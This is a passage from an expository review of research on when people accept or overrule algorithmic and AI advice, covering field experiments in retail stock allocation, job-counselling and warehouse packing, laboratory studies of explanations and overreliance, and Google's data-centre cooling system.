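The unlike advisers look even better when right and wrong advice are considered separately. The statistical estimates of Grgić-Hlača and colleagues imply that, when an adviser contradicted them, people accepted 47% of the humanlike advisers' right answers and 34% of their wrong ones. For the unlike advisers, the figures were 36% and 12%, a gap nearly twice as wide. This makes sense because the unlike advisers made their mistakes on cases that people found easy and could check for themselves. The humanlike advisers' mistakes were harder to spot because many people would have made them too.

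Advice that seemed obviously wrong was usually wrong in that experiment but right in the kitchen. Operators need to know which kind of system they have before they treat surprising advice as a warning. A few rounds of feedback can help only if the surprising cases come up often enough.

### When outcomes are slow or rare

The kitchen was ideal for learning from results. The same plan always took the same number of steps, players saw a new result every few minutes, and a failed attempt cost them at most a small bonus. For most counterintuitive decisions, the feedback is much less informative.

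In the bread shop, for example, even the best order could look wrong on a day of unusual demand. When demand varied widely, people's trust in the algorithm ended about one point lower on the seven-point scale than when demand was stable, and they followed its advice less as the rounds went on. Altintas and colleagues suspect that people judged each order by how closely it matched that day's demand, whereas the algorithm was maximising long-run profit.

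One operator can learn little from noisy outcomes. Suppose following a system's odd advice succeeds in 65% of cases and the operator's own choice succeeds in 60%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference at the usual 5% significance level, the operator would need about 1,500 cases of each, which would take more than fifty years at one case a week.

A hospital or company can collect results faster by pooling them across operators, and can then show each operator the system's record. The record would have to show results for rare situations separately and include a fair comparison. If operators follow odd advice only when a case looks easy, the results will make the system look better than it is, just as intensive care made asthma look harmless.

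Simulators can also provide quick results. A trainee could try an odd recommendation many times without endangering anyone, and see what else has to change for it to work. But the simulator must predict the consequences correctly, which is easy for cooking burgers and much harder for treating sepsis. Where nobody can build such a simulator and no adequate record exists, the operator has only the advice and any reasons given for it.

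## Retail stock and warehouse packing: when staff overrule the algorithm

Staff who allocate stock to shops must decide how much of each product to send before they know what customers will buy. The players in the virtual bread shop faced the same uncertainty, but these decisions affect real revenue. *Why Providing Humans with Interpretable Algorithms May, Counterintuitively, Lead to Lower Decision-making Performance* (DeStefano, Kellogg and colleagues, 2022) reports a field experiment with allocators at a large fashion company. The experiment compared advice from a model the allocators could understand with advice from one they could not.

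### Two models for the same job

The company was Tapestry, the New York group behind Coach and Kate Spade. Brown, in *Why employees are more likely to second-guess interpretable algorithms*, describes the two models. For half of the decisions, allocators saw a recommendation based on a weighted average of the previous three weeks' sales:

forecast = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃

Here s₁ is last week's sales, s₂ and s₃ are sales in the two weeks before, and the weights add up to 1. If the weights were 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, a shop that had sold 10 bags last week, 6 the week before and 2 the week before that would get a forecast of 7.2 bags. For the other half of the decisions, a machine-learning model gave the advice, using 16 weeks of sales and information such as promotions and holidays. Allocators could not trace how it reached a number. Both models gave recommendations that conflicted with the allocators'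 first judgements.

Allocators accepted the opaque model's advice more often and got better results with it. When they overruled the simple model, shops ran out of stock more often, sold fewer items and took in less revenue. DeStefano and colleagues say the two models performed similarly, so they don't attribute the better results to better forecasts.

The earlier formula for disagreements applies only loosely here, because a stock quantity isn't a yes/no decision. Even so, the better results at Tapestry may have come simply from persuading staff to follow the model, which helps only when the model is right in most disagreements.

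### Why allocators overruled the model they understood

To explain the result, DeStefano and colleagues conducted 31 interviews with 14 employees, ten of whom made the stock decisions. They identified a habit they call overconfident troubleshooting, in which allocators overestimated how well they understood the process. When a recommendation looked odd, allocators inspected the simple model's reasoning, made up a story about how its inputs had produced its output, and used the story to overrule it.

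An allocator who sees the forecast of 7.2 bags might recall that last week included a holiday, decide that the 10 sales were a fluke, and send only five bags. The holiday may well have raised sales, but they had already climbed from 2 to 6 before it, and the allocator has no good way to tell how much of the latest rise will last. With a readable model, it is easy to find a plausible reason to doubt one input but much harder to work out the right correction. Participants in the bread-shop experiment reacted similarly when they saw how the algorithm calculated its orders.

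Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) provide some support from a different setting in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*. They found that people gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they overestimated how accurate their own information was, and less because they underestimated the AI. If the same is true of allocators, telling them how good the model is would address the smaller cause.

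The other mechanism is what DeStefano and colleagues call social proofing. Allocators knew that respected colleagues had helped develop and test the opaque model, and this reassured them when they were uncertain. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection* summarises two studies that are consistent with this. In an experiment by Greiner and colleagues, participants estimating Airbnb prices relied more on an algorithm when the researchers presented it as incorporating human expertise. In a study by Liu and colleagues, ride-sharing drivers were less likely to follow recommendations that other drivers' behaviour contradicted.

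Colleagues who test a model may catch its obvious faults, so their involvement is some evidence that the model works, but poor evidence about any particular odd recommendation. The interviews are also limited because people asked why they overruled a model may give reasons they thought of afterwards.

### Readability, data or colleagues

The models at Tapestry differed in their data and in coworkers' involvement as well as in readability, so the higher acceptance of the opaque model doesn't establish that readable models make people reject good advice. DeStefano and colleagues attribute that acceptance to the combination of coworkers' involvement and opacity. Their experiment didn't test a simple model that coworkers had helped build, or an opaque model with added explanations.

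The difference in data still matters even though overall performance was similar, because two forecasts with the same average error can go wrong in different weeks. An average of recent sales tends to be too low just before a holiday, and an allocator can anticipate this. The other model's mistakes may have been just as large but harder to notice.

The simple model may also have looked too simple for the job. People use an algorithm's advice much less when they think the algorithm is too simple for the task, while thinking it too complex has no significant effect. Showing people how an algorithm works can therefore disappoint them and make them use it less. An average of three weeks' sales is easy to dismiss in a business that depends on holidays and promotions. A readable model with more inputs should have done better if perceived simplicity was the cause, but it would have given allocators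 more to argue with if the cause was overconfident troubleshooting.

In *Attribution and Persuasion*, Li, Li and colleagues (2024) offer a theory that helps explain why the extra data could matter. In their mathematical model, a person may disagree with an AI because the AI noticed something the person overlooked, or because the two interpret the same facts differently. People give way easily when they have overlooked something, but yielding on interpretation means conceding that the AI has better judgement. If the AI reveals the facts it used and which it considers important, the person can tell why the two disagree. When the AI reveals only its recommendation, the person has to allow that they may have overlooked something, which makes the recommendation more persuasive.

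Suppose that oversights cause 50 of 100 disagreements, and that the AI is right in 80% of those. In the other 50, which concern interpretation, the person thinks the AI is right only 40% of the time. With a readable AI, the person accepts its advice about oversights and rejects the rest. With an opaque AI, the person can't separate the cases, expects it to be right 60% of the time overall, and accepts everything. The results depend on whether the person's opinion about interpretation is accurate:

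| AI actually right about interpretation | Correct with readable AI | Correct with opaque AI |
|---|---|---|
| 40%, as the person thinks | 40 + 30 = 70 | 40 + 20 = 60 |
| 60%, so the person is overconfident | 40 + 20 = 60 | 40 + 30 = 70 |

Hiding the algorithm's reasons helps an overconfident person and harms one who judges their own ability correctly. It also improves decisions in Li and colleagues' model, even though they assume a rational person, because it can reduce the pressure to reject good advice in order to look competent and can encourage people to gather more evidence of their own.

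The theory fits Tapestry quite well. Allocators could see that the simple model used only recent sales, so they had little reason to think it accounted for anything they had missed. The other model might have, because it used 13 more weeks of sales, as well as promotions and holidays. Its extra data could therefore have raised acceptance even if allocators had been able to follow every step of the calculation. A better test would use one machine-learning model throughout, show the explanation to half of the allocators, and tell half of each group that colleagues had helped build the model.

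### Explanations that match what staff already believe

Explanations can also make staff too comfortable with a recommendation. *Explainability's Gain is Optimality's Loss?* (Wan, Belo and Zejnilović, 2022) reports a field experiment at a European public employment agency from October 2019 to June 2020. When someone registered as unemployed, an algorithm used 95 facts about the person and the job centre to rate the risk of long-term unemployment as low, medium or high. A counsellor then kept or replaced the rating and scored their own confidence in the final decision from 1 to 5.

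At three of the six job centres, counsellors also saw the six facts that had contributed most to the rating. The SHAP method calculated each fact's contribution by averaging how much it changed the prediction across all possible combinations of the other facts. Wan and colleagues inferred from the counsellors' decisions which facts the counsellors treated as strong causes of unemployment. When the explanation listed those facts, counsellors became relatively more confident in the final rating.

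An algorithm that relies on the same facts as a counsellor is more likely to be right only if the counsellor's beliefs are sound. If they are not, the explanation makes a shared error look like confirmation. A counterintuitive rating often rests on less familiar facts, so these explanations could favour conventional ratings over unusual ones that are equally accurate. The confidence scores can't show whether that happened, or whether the ratings became less accurate. The researchers also randomised only six job centres, so differences between centres could have influenced the results, although Wan and colleagues consider this highly unlikely.

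The lists were also easy to misread. If "aged 56 or over" appears among the reasons for a high rating, it means that age raised the algorithm's estimate. A counsellor could take it to mean that age causes long-term unemployment, which the algorithm does not show.

Allocators at Tapestry used the simple model's reasoning to reject its advice, while counsellors were reassured by reasons that matched their own. In both workplaces, staff used information about how the algorithm worked to judge its advice against their existing beliefs. This improves decisions if those beliefs include information the algorithm lacks.

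### When an override adds knowledge

Companies have good reasons to let staff overrule algorithms. Caro and Sáez de Tejada Cuenca, in *Believing in Analytics*, mention automatic pricing that set a textbook's price at $23 million and thousands of products' prices at £0.01. Most employees would have stopped those prices without an explanation, just as clinicians rejected the AI Clinician's tiny dose of fluid. More ordinary overrides are harder to judge. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues, who studied pricing managers at the online retailer Zalando, point out that a manager may have expertise the algorithm lacks or may be overconfident.

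In a large field experiment by Kesavan and colleagues, summarised in the special issue's introduction, a US chain that sells car parts let staff adjust the forecasts that fed into an inventory algorithm. This raised profits by an average of 4.92%, with the greatest gains for products with high margins, little sales history, or large suppliers. It makes sense that people can help with products that have little history, since the algorithm has few past sales to learn from.

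Staff at the car-parts chain changed an input and let the algorithm calculate the result, while allocators at Tapestry overruled the final recommendation. Changing the input lets people contribute what they know about demand without having to calculate the best stock level themselves. The companies and products were too different for this comparison to show that changing inputs is generally better, but that would be easy to test.

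People also need to recognise when they know something the algorithm doesn't. Balakrishnan and colleagues found in three forecasting experiments that people tend to average their own estimate with the algorithm's in fixed proportions, whether or not they have useful private information. Suppose an algorithm recommends 10 coats for a shop. In one week the manager has a hunch that 14 would be better but has no extra information, and 10 is the right number. In another week a customer has promised to buy eight extra coats, so the right number is 18. A manager who always chooses the midpoint sends 12 coats in the first week, two too many, and 14 in the second, four too few.

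Balakrishnan and colleagues reduced this error by telling people which inputs the algorithm used. The manager could then see that the promised purchase wasn't among them. This is a very limited explanation, but it helps people tell a well-founded override from a hunch. The Tapestry result suggests this isn't always enough. The simple model's inputs were obvious to the allocators, yet their overrides made results worse, perhaps because they knew what the model had left out but not how much it mattered.

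People can still make good overrides when they are given fuller explanations. Wang and colleagues asked human evaluators to work with an algorithm on loan applications, varying how much information the evaluators had and whether they saw the algorithm's rationale. According to the special issue's introduction, evaluators and algorithm together did better than either alone in all four versions of the experiment. Evaluators added the most value when inconsistencies in the algorithm's recommendations led them to override flawed ones. The inconsistencies gave them a specific reason to suspect an error, which surprise alone would not have done.

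Some overrides come from a difference in goals. IESE Insight describes a system that recommended clearance prices to managers at the clothing chain Zara. It was designed to maximise revenue by the end of the sale, which could mean smaller discounts at the start, but managers focused on getting rid of stock ignored its recommendations. Explaining how the system forecast demand would have done little to change their minds, because a manager can accept the forecast and still want to clear the stock sooner.

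### Letting staff adjust the advice

Dietvorst and colleagues, who documented algorithm aversion in 2015, reported in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018) that people are more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify it, even slightly. Letting them modify it doesn't require them to understand how it works.

A limit on the size of the adjustment also limits the damage. Suppose an algorithm's forecasts are off by 10 items on average and employees' own forecasts by 15. If employees have to take the algorithm's forecast or leave it, and 40% take it, the average error is

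0.4 × 10 + 0.6 × 15 = 13

Now suppose that they may change the forecast by up to two items, and that 70% therefore use it. Even if every adjustment is two items in the wrong direction, the average error is

0.7 × 12 + 0.3 × 15 = 12.9

If the adjustments neither help nor harm on average, it falls to 11.5. The percentages are invented, but the calculation shows why a company might tolerate useless adjustments if allowing them leads staff to use the algorithm more.

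A strict limit would stop the shop manager from adding the eight coats a customer had promised to buy, so staff need a way to make larger changes when they can point to a fact the algorithm lacks. Small adjustments are also safer for a single quantity, such as a number of coats, than for a plan whose parts depend on each other, such as the AI Clinician's combined doses.

### Planning for overrides in a warehouse

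Designers can also predict when workers will depart from an algorithm's instructions and allow for it. *Predicting Human Discretion to Adjust Algorithmic Prescription* reports a large field experiment of this approach in warehouse operations. Dennis Zhang and his co-authors designed a packing algorithm for the Chinese online retailer Alibaba that took workers' behaviour into account to reduce packing time. Olin Blog, from the business school that gave Zhang an award for the research, says it could save Alibaba more than $2.6 million a year. That figure is a projection from an institution with an interest in promoting the work.

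A simplified example shows how such an algorithm could save money. Imagine one that always chooses the smallest box into which an order should fit. Some orders are awkward to pack, so the worker gives up on the small box and fetches a larger one. Let s be the extra cost of the larger box, t the cost of the time lost by switching, and p the chance that the worker will switch. Relative to a successful small-box packing, choosing the small box costs p(s + t) on average, while choosing the large box from the start costs s. The large box is therefore cheaper whenever

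p > s / (s + t)

If the larger box costs an extra 5 cents and switching wastes 20 cents of labour, the algorithm should choose the larger box whenever the chance that the packer will switch to it exceeds 20%. This plan looks wasteful if packers are assumed to follow every instruction, but it works better with real packers. Similarly, the chess engines succeeded because they chose moves their weaker partners could follow up.

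The company needs records of past overrides to estimate p, and it can also use them to learn what workers know. If workers keep rejecting the small box for one product, the company may have recorded that product's dimensions wrongly, and correcting them would be better than just predicting the override.

The method is harder to apply where overrides reflect misplaced confidence. If allocators usually cut a recommended shipment by two bags, a designer could make the algorithm recommend 12 when the best number is 10. This might work for a while, but allocators who discovered the inflated numbers would have good reason to cut them further, and would no longer know which recommendations to take at face value. Choosing a larger box is not deceptive in this way, because the larger box is the better choice once the worker's likely response is taken into account.

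## Laboratory tests: do explanations help people reject bad advice?

The field experiment at Tapestry couldn't isolate the effect of readability. In a laboratory, researchers can keep the advice the same and change only the explanation. They can also include wrong advice on purpose and count how often people accept it, without leaving a shop short of stock.

### The standard experiment

Experiments usually divide participants at random into three groups. One decides alone, one sees the AI's recommendations, and one sees the recommendations with explanations. Apart from chance, any difference between the last two groups comes from the explanations.

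Alufaisan, Marusich and colleagues tested 300 people this way in *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* Half judged whether someone had a high income, and half judged whether a criminal defendant would reoffend within two years. Each explanation was a short rule listing facts about the person that were enough to produce the AI's prediction, whatever the other facts were.

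On the income task, where the AI was right about 84% of the time, its predictions made people more accurate, but adding explanations made no significant difference. On the reoffending task, where the AI was right about 69% of the time, neither the predictions nor the explanations had a significant effect. People could tell right predictions from wrong ones to some extent, and explanations did not significantly change that. Alufaisan and colleagues chose their sample size to detect medium effects, so they could have missed a small benefit.

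### More acceptance of right and wrong advice

Some earlier experiments found that explanations raise accuracy. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal, Wu and colleagues, 2020) points out that in these experiments the AI alone was more accurate than the people it advised. In one test with fake hotel reviews, people alone were right 51.1% of the time, the AI 87.0%, and people with the AI's help 74.6%. Those people would have done better by accepting all of the AI's advice, so an explanation could raise their score just by persuading them to accept more of it.

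Bansal and colleagues therefore chose tasks that people and the AI did about equally well. Online workers judged whether beer or book reviews were positive, or answered logic questions from a law school admission test. The AI was right on 84% of the reviews and 65% of the logic questions. The comparison group saw the AI's recommendation and its confidence, such as 63%. Other groups also saw explanations. In the reviews, highlighting marked words that had influenced the AI, while the logic questions came with short arguments written by a person. About 100 people took part in each version of each task.

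On the beer reviews, people alone scored 82%, people who saw the AI's confidence scored 89%, and people who also saw an explanation of the recommended answer scored 88%. In all three tasks, people with the AI's help were more accurate than either the AI or people working alone, but adding explanations never raised accuracy significantly above showing only the AI's confidence.

This lack of an overall effect concealed two opposite effects. Explaining the recommended answer tended to make people more accurate when the AI was right and, on the beer reviews and logic questions, less accurate when it was wrong. If the AI is right in 84% of cases, accepting its right advice one percentage point more often cancels out accepting its wrong advice about five points more often (0.84 / 0.16 = 5.25). An explanation can therefore make people much worse at catching errors without lowering their overall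 accuracy.

The book reviews were an exception, because explanations raised participants' accuracy by 5% compared with confidence alone when the AI was wrong. Most people could judge the reviews the AI got wrong correctly without help, so Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants noticed some blatant errors and learned to rely on the AI less. This fits the earlier finding that people are better at resisting a machine's wrong answers when its mistakes are on cases they find easy.

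Bansal and colleagues also tried to make people more suspicious when the AI's confidence was low, using an "adaptive" explanation that highlighted evidence for the opposite answer as well as the AI's own. People agreed with the AI less often in those cases, but their accuracy did not rise significantly. The AI was still right on 18 of the 25 low-confidence reviews in each set, so a general increase in suspicion would have made people reject a lot of good advice.

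Better explanations did not help either. One of the researchers chose the most convincing phrases by hand. Participants on the beer task who saw these phrases were not significantly more accurate than those who saw only the AI's confidence, although more of them rated the AI's help as useful (70% compared with 57%).

### A visible formula and a missed mistake

The highlighted words were after-the-fact explanations, and a model that people can read directly might do better. *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested such a model. In the first experiment, 1,250 people estimated the prices of New York flats, most with a model's help. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each flat, and everyone with a model saw the same predicted price. Some also saw the model's formula, which multiplied each fact it used by a weight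 and added the results. The formula used all eight facts for half of the people with a model, and only the number of bathrooms and the floor area for the other half.

People who saw the two-fact formula were the best at guessing what the model would predict, so they evidently understood it. But on ordinary flats they followed its predictions no more closely than people with an opaque eight-fact model did, even though copying the model's predictions would have made them more accurate.

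The researchers then showed everyone a flat with one bedroom and three bathrooms. The formula added $350,000 for each bathroom regardless of the number of bedrooms, so the two extra bathrooms raised the predicted price by $700,000. People who could see the formula corrected this absurd price less than people who couldn't, even though the formula was a completely faithful explanation and included the number that caused the mistake. The same thing happened when Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues repeated the experiment with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth. The effects were fairly small, roughly 0.2 and 0.3 standard deviations when calculated from the reported test statistics.

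This was probably because people busy reading the weights overlooked how unusual the flat was. In a third experiment, 1,000 people estimated all the prices before seeing any model, and those who then saw a formula corrected its mistakes better than participants in the first two experiments. In a fourth, some participants saw a note that the flat was unusual, and the difference between the visible and hidden formulas essentially disappeared.

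A developer could produce such a note automatically, without explaining the model, by comparing each new case with the training data. It would have been useful in Go, where the looped groups that fooled KataGo are rare in ordinary games. Operators might start to ignore the notes if they appeared too often, but the experiment had only two unusual flats and could not test this. One of them, the three-bathroom flat, was invented, so it had no true price. The other, with one bedroom and two bathrooms, had been sold. People who saw the formula estimated that flat's price less accurately than people with an opaque model, and people with no model did best.

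These online participants accepted too much of a readable model's worst advice, unlike the allocators at Tapestry, who rejected too much of the advice from theirs. The participants knew less about flats than the allocators knew about their products, so they had less basis for disputing a price and may have assumed it was sound because they could see the calculation.

### When checking is cheaper than doing the task

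In *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argue that explanations failed in earlier experiments because checking them took about as much effort as doing the task. Reading an argument about a logic question is nearly as much work as answering the question. In another experiment, people estimated the calories in a photographed meal, and the AI's explanation broke the meal into ingredients whose calories they would also have had to guess.

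On this view, over-reliance is a choice about effort. Let L be what a right answer is worth to a person, e the chance that the AI is wrong, and c the cost of finding the right answer. Someone who simply accepts the advice can expect (1 − e)L, and someone who makes the effort gets L − c. The effort is worthwhile if

c < eL

A person can find the answer by doing the task or by checking the explanation. An explanation therefore changes what a sensible person does only if the effort of checking it is less than eL and the effort of doing the task is greater than eL.

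Suppose a right answer is worth 50 cents and the AI is wrong one time in five, so that accepting its answer blindly loses 10 cents on average (eL). If solving an easy maze takes 5 cents' worth of effort, people will solve it themselves and don't need an explanation. If solving a hard maze takes 30 cents' worth, they will accept the AI's answer blindly unless checking the explanation takes less than 10 cents' worth.

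Vasconcelos and colleagues tested this account in five studies with 731 people, who tried to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. On easy mazes, people accepted the AI's wrong answers equally often with and without explanations. On harder mazes, they accepted fewer wrong answers when they saw explanations, especially ones that were easier to understand. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when they earned more for right ones. In the last study, participants placed a higher monetary value on explanations that were easy to follow and on explanations for hard mazes.

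These are the clearest laboratory results in favour of explanations, but the task suits explanations unusually well. Anyone can check a route through a maze by tracing it, and a route that reaches the exit is right no matter how the AI found it. Raymond Fok and Daniel Weld, who were both on Bansal's team, generalised this in *In Search of Verifiability* (2023). They argue that an explanation improves decisions only to the extent that it lets a person verify the AI's answer, and that describing the AI's reasoning is not enough. They add that most tasks don't allow easy verification, whatever the explanation. For example, no explanation can prove that a pneumonia patient will survive at home.

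The inequality also predicts when people will check. With a system that is wrong one time in a hundred, eL in the example falls to half a cent, and almost nobody will look at the explanation. But a counterintuitive recommendation suggests that this case may be different. When the operator has already reached another answer, the relevant chance of error is 1 − q, which can be far higher than the system's overall error rate. People therefore have most to gain from checking advice that surprises them, provided they have already formed a view of their own.

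### Making people think first

Designers can also prevent people from accepting advice without thinking. In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos tested "cognitive forcing functions", such as making people wait before they see the AI's explanation. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, these functions led people to accept less wrong advice, but also less right advice. People performed best in the conditions they liked and trusted least.

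If the AI is right in 80% of disagreements, forcing people to think improves decisions overall only if it reduces acceptance of wrong advice by more than four percentage points for every point it reduces acceptance of right advice. It is therefore better suited to a system that is often wrong. Its unpopularity is also a practical problem, since staff may work around a delay they resent, and a company that chose its displays based on users' preferences would probably drop it.

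### How intuition reveals errors

Few real decisions are as easy to check as a route through a maze. Usually a person has to judge whether the AI's reasons make sense, which requires some prior idea of what good reasons look like. Chen, Feng and colleagues (2022) call such ideas "intuition", whether they come from knowledge or habit, and argue in *Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* that explanations can't reveal errors without them.

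They argue that standard methods derive an explanation from the model alone, so it contains no information about the world that the model lacks. If the model has wrongly learned that asthma protects pneumonia patients, its explanation will contain the same error. Someone who knows nothing about the task can learn from explanations how the model behaves but not when it is wrong, and does best by accepting every prediction. A doctor can do better by using medical knowledge to check the explanation for relevance (whether a fact should matter at all) or mechanism (whether it pushes the prediction in the right direction). The asthma rule failed on mechanism, and the misplaced heatmaps in the X-ray experiment failed on relevance.

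To test the role of intuition, Chen, Feng and colleagues asked 242 people to judge whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year from two facts, age and education. A simulated AI gave a prediction and highlighted the fact it had supposedly relied on. For 106 participants, the researchers renamed the facts "feature A" and "feature B" so they couldn't use what they knew about education and pay. These participants agreed with the AI 70.6% of the time, compared with 54.3% for those who saw the real names. The difference is large, about 0.9 standard deviations.

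The answers of 70 participants in the group with real names are more informative about counterintuitive advice. These participants said beforehand that education matters more than age and that income rises with both. Each profile described either a person in their twenties with a master's degree or a person in their late forties who had left education after middle school. The participants would therefore have expected the graduate to earn more than $50,000 and the older person to earn less. The table shows how often they agreed with each combination of prediction and highlighted fact.

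| AI's prediction | Highlighted fact | Do prediction and reason fit together? | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| As expected | Education | Yes | 90.7% |
| As expected | Age | No | 83.6% |
| Contrary to expectation | Age | Yes | 25.0% |
| Contrary to expectation | Education | No | 22.1% |

When the AI predicted what people expected, they agreed seven percentage points more often if the reason was sensible than if it was nonsensical, a statistically significant difference. When the prediction was counterintuitive, the quality of the reason hardly mattered. For example, a 24-year-old's age is a sensible reason to predict that her income is low, but her master's degree is not. People accepted counterintuitive predictions 25.0% of the time with a sensible reason and 22.1% with a nonsensical one. With two profiles of each kind per person, that is 35 and 31 acceptances out of 140. Chen, Feng and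 colleagues do not discuss this comparison, and the numbers are too small to rule out a moderate effect. But they suggest that a short, reasonable explanation does little to make people accept a prediction they already disbelieve. The predictions had no right answers, so the experiment can't show whether people were wise to reject them. The median participant also spent only about three minutes on the whole task.

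Intuition can also lead people to reject good advice because a true explanation of it seems wrong. Chen, Feng and colleagues describe a model that detects fake hotel reviews and treats the word "Chicago" as a sign of a fake. The fake reviews in this dataset came from paid writers describing hotels in Chicago, and people who invent a stay are less likely to mention a particular street or neighbourhood, so the general name of the city is a useful clue. Most people who saw only the highlighted word would consider it irrelevant and conclude that the model had made a mistake. Operators who are told why the word matters can recognise the pattern for themselves, as the grandmasters did with AlphaZero's ideas.

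Chen, Feng and colleagues suggest adding information about errors to explanations, for instance that the model is right 90% of the time when "Chicago" is an important clue. An operator could use such a figure without understanding the clue. A similar figure would be a good test of the asthma rule, but the hospital had few of the records it would require, those of asthmatic patients treated at home.

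### Examples compared with lists of factors

Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, listened to people as they used explanations. (Two different people named Chen led the two papers on intuition.) The 26 participants, many of them engineers and researchers, either predicted incomes or guessed people's professions from online biographies. They first decided 16 cases alone, then saw the same cases again with the AI's prediction and an explanation.

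Half of the cases came with a feature-based explanation, which showed how strongly each fact or word had influenced the prediction. The other half came with an example-based explanation, which showed two similar people from the training data, what the AI predicted for them, and what was actually true. The researchers selected cases so that the AI was right on 62.5% of them. The table gives overall accuracy. For disagreements in which either the person or the AI was right, it also gives how often people ended up with the right answer when the AI was right, and with a wrong answer when the AI was wrong. These shares correspond to a and b in the earlier formula, except that a few of the wrong answers people gave about professions may not have been the AI's.

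| Task | Explanation | Overall accuracy | Right advice accepted (a) | Wrong answer after wrong advice (b) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Incomes | None, no AI | 61.1% | – | – |
| Incomes | Features | 60.6% | 70.6% | 57.1% |
| Incomes | Examples | 71.1% | 66.7% | 50.0% |
| Professions | None, no AI | 60.0% | – | – |
| Professions | Features | 64.4% | 72.2% | 58.8% |
| Professions | Examples | 71.2% | 58.3% | 25.0% |

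Feature-based explanations were slightly better at getting people to accept right advice that contradicted them. But they had a similar effect when the advice was wrong, and people then abandoned more than half of their own correct answers. Example-based explanations made people harder to persuade in general, and much harder to persuade of a wrong profession. With features, people switched to right advice about 13 percentage points more often than to wrong advice, both when judging incomes and when judging professions. With examples, the difference was 17 points for incomes and 33 for professions.

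Examples also helped in cases the formula leaves out, where the person and the AI had both been wrong. People in these cases found the right answer 29% of the time for incomes and 21% for professions after seeing examples, compared with 4% and 9% after seeing features. Most explanations are meant for disagreements, but an explanation is the only warning an operator has when they agree with a mistaken system.

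The think-aloud recordings suggest why examples worked better. When the AI had been wrong about both of the similar people, participants thought it might be wrong again, and most were eager to overrule it. Feature lists rarely gave such a clear signal. The coloured words also distracted people from reading the biography and forming their own opinion, and some participants who couldn't make sense of those words accepted the prediction anyway.

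This advantage fits the theoretical argument, since the examples included the true outcomes for similar people, which the model's predictions alone do not show. Participants were not just copying those outcomes, because that would have made them only 63% accurate on incomes and 60% on professions. The result also suggests that Fok and Weld's claim is a little too strict, because two similar cases can help people judge when to doubt an answer even though they can't verify it.

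The evidence is thin, however. Each percentage for a or b comes from only 14 to 24 decisions. No group saw the AI's predictions without explanations, and people may have improved partly because they were seeing each case a second time. Chen, Liao and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wang and Yin in which examples did less than features to help people rely on an AI appropriately, though its examples were of a different kind. When an operator faces a truly unusual case, even the nearest past examples might not be very similar to it.

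### Pooled results on trust and accuracy

Experiments differ in their tasks, participants and explanations, so a meta-analysis, which statistically combines the results of many studies, could show whether explanations help on average. *Is Trust Correlated With Explainability in AI?* (Atf and Lewis, 2025) combined 90 studies and found a correlation of about 0.20 (95% confidence interval 0.17 to 0.22) between how explainable an AI system was and how much people trusted it. Differences in explainability therefore account for about 4% of the variation in trust.

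About 78% of the variation between studies' results was not due to chance, and the spread that Atf and Lewis report implies true correlations from roughly zero to nearly 0.4, depending on the setting. They searched only for computing papers that used both "explainability" and "trust" in the title, summary or keywords, so they could easily have missed an experiment that used the term "interpretability" and measured people's decisions.

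Most of the 90 studies measured trust with questionnaires, so even a strong correlation would not have shown that explanations improve decisions. *Is Conversational XAI All You Need?* (2025), which tested an assistant that explains an AI's advice in conversation, found that people who trusted the AI more accepted more of its advice, both right and wrong. The two effects offset each other, and trust did not correlate significantly with accuracy.

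*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations, and whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference. Combinations tended to gain when people were better than the AI and to lose when the AI was better. The earlier formula predicts this pattern if people accept some wrong advice but also reject much of the advice from a system that is usually right.

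These averages mix surprising advice with advice people would have agreed with anyway. Only two experiments in this section, the ones with the three-bathroom flat and the contrary income predictions, deliberately varied how strange the advice looked.

None of these experiments used operators trained for the task. Most participants were members of the public who did simple jobs online for a few dollars and had little at stake. Professionals know more about what counts as a good reason, so they should be better at spotting a false one. That knowledge could also make them quicker to dismiss a true reason that contradicts their training, as some clinicians may have done when the AI Clinician recommended early vasopressors.

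## Data-centre cooling: limits and checks in place of explanations

People in the laboratory tests had to judge an AI system's advice from highlighted words or short arguments, but operators in a data centre can soon check on an electricity meter whether unusual advice saved energy. Pumps, cooling towers and refrigeration machines called chillers remove the heat that the servers give off. Google and DeepMind first built a system that advised operators on how to run this equipment, then one that ran it directly.

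### From advice to direct control

*DeepMind AI Reduces Google Data Centre Cooling Bill by 40%* (Evans and Gao, 2016) describes the advisory system. Its developers trained neural networks on past readings from thousands of sensors to predict PUE, a building's total energy use divided by its computers' energy use. Other networks predicted temperature and pressure over the next hour so that the developers could rule out settings that would break operating limits.

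The company reports that the system cut the energy used for cooling by up to 40% and the PUE overhead, the part of PUE above 1, by 15%. At a site with a PUE of 1.20, a 15% cut in overhead would lower PUE to 1.17 and save 2.5% of the building's energy. The published evidence is a graph of one typical day at one site, which shows PUE falling when the recommendations are switched on and rising when they are switched off.

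Operators had to carry out the system's recommendations themselves. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that they learned new practices from the system, such as spreading the cooling load over more machines. But the operators found that following the recommendations took too much effort and supervision. In this account, they asked whether they could get similar savings without doing the work by hand, and did not ask for more explanation.

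Google then let the system act directly. Every five minutes it reads the sensors, predicts the effects of possible actions and chooses the ones that should use the least energy. Operators no longer have to judge each decision, and some of the decisions surprised them. One operator, Dan Fuenffinger, was amazed that the system learned to use winter weather to produce colder water than normal, which reduced the energy needed for cooling.

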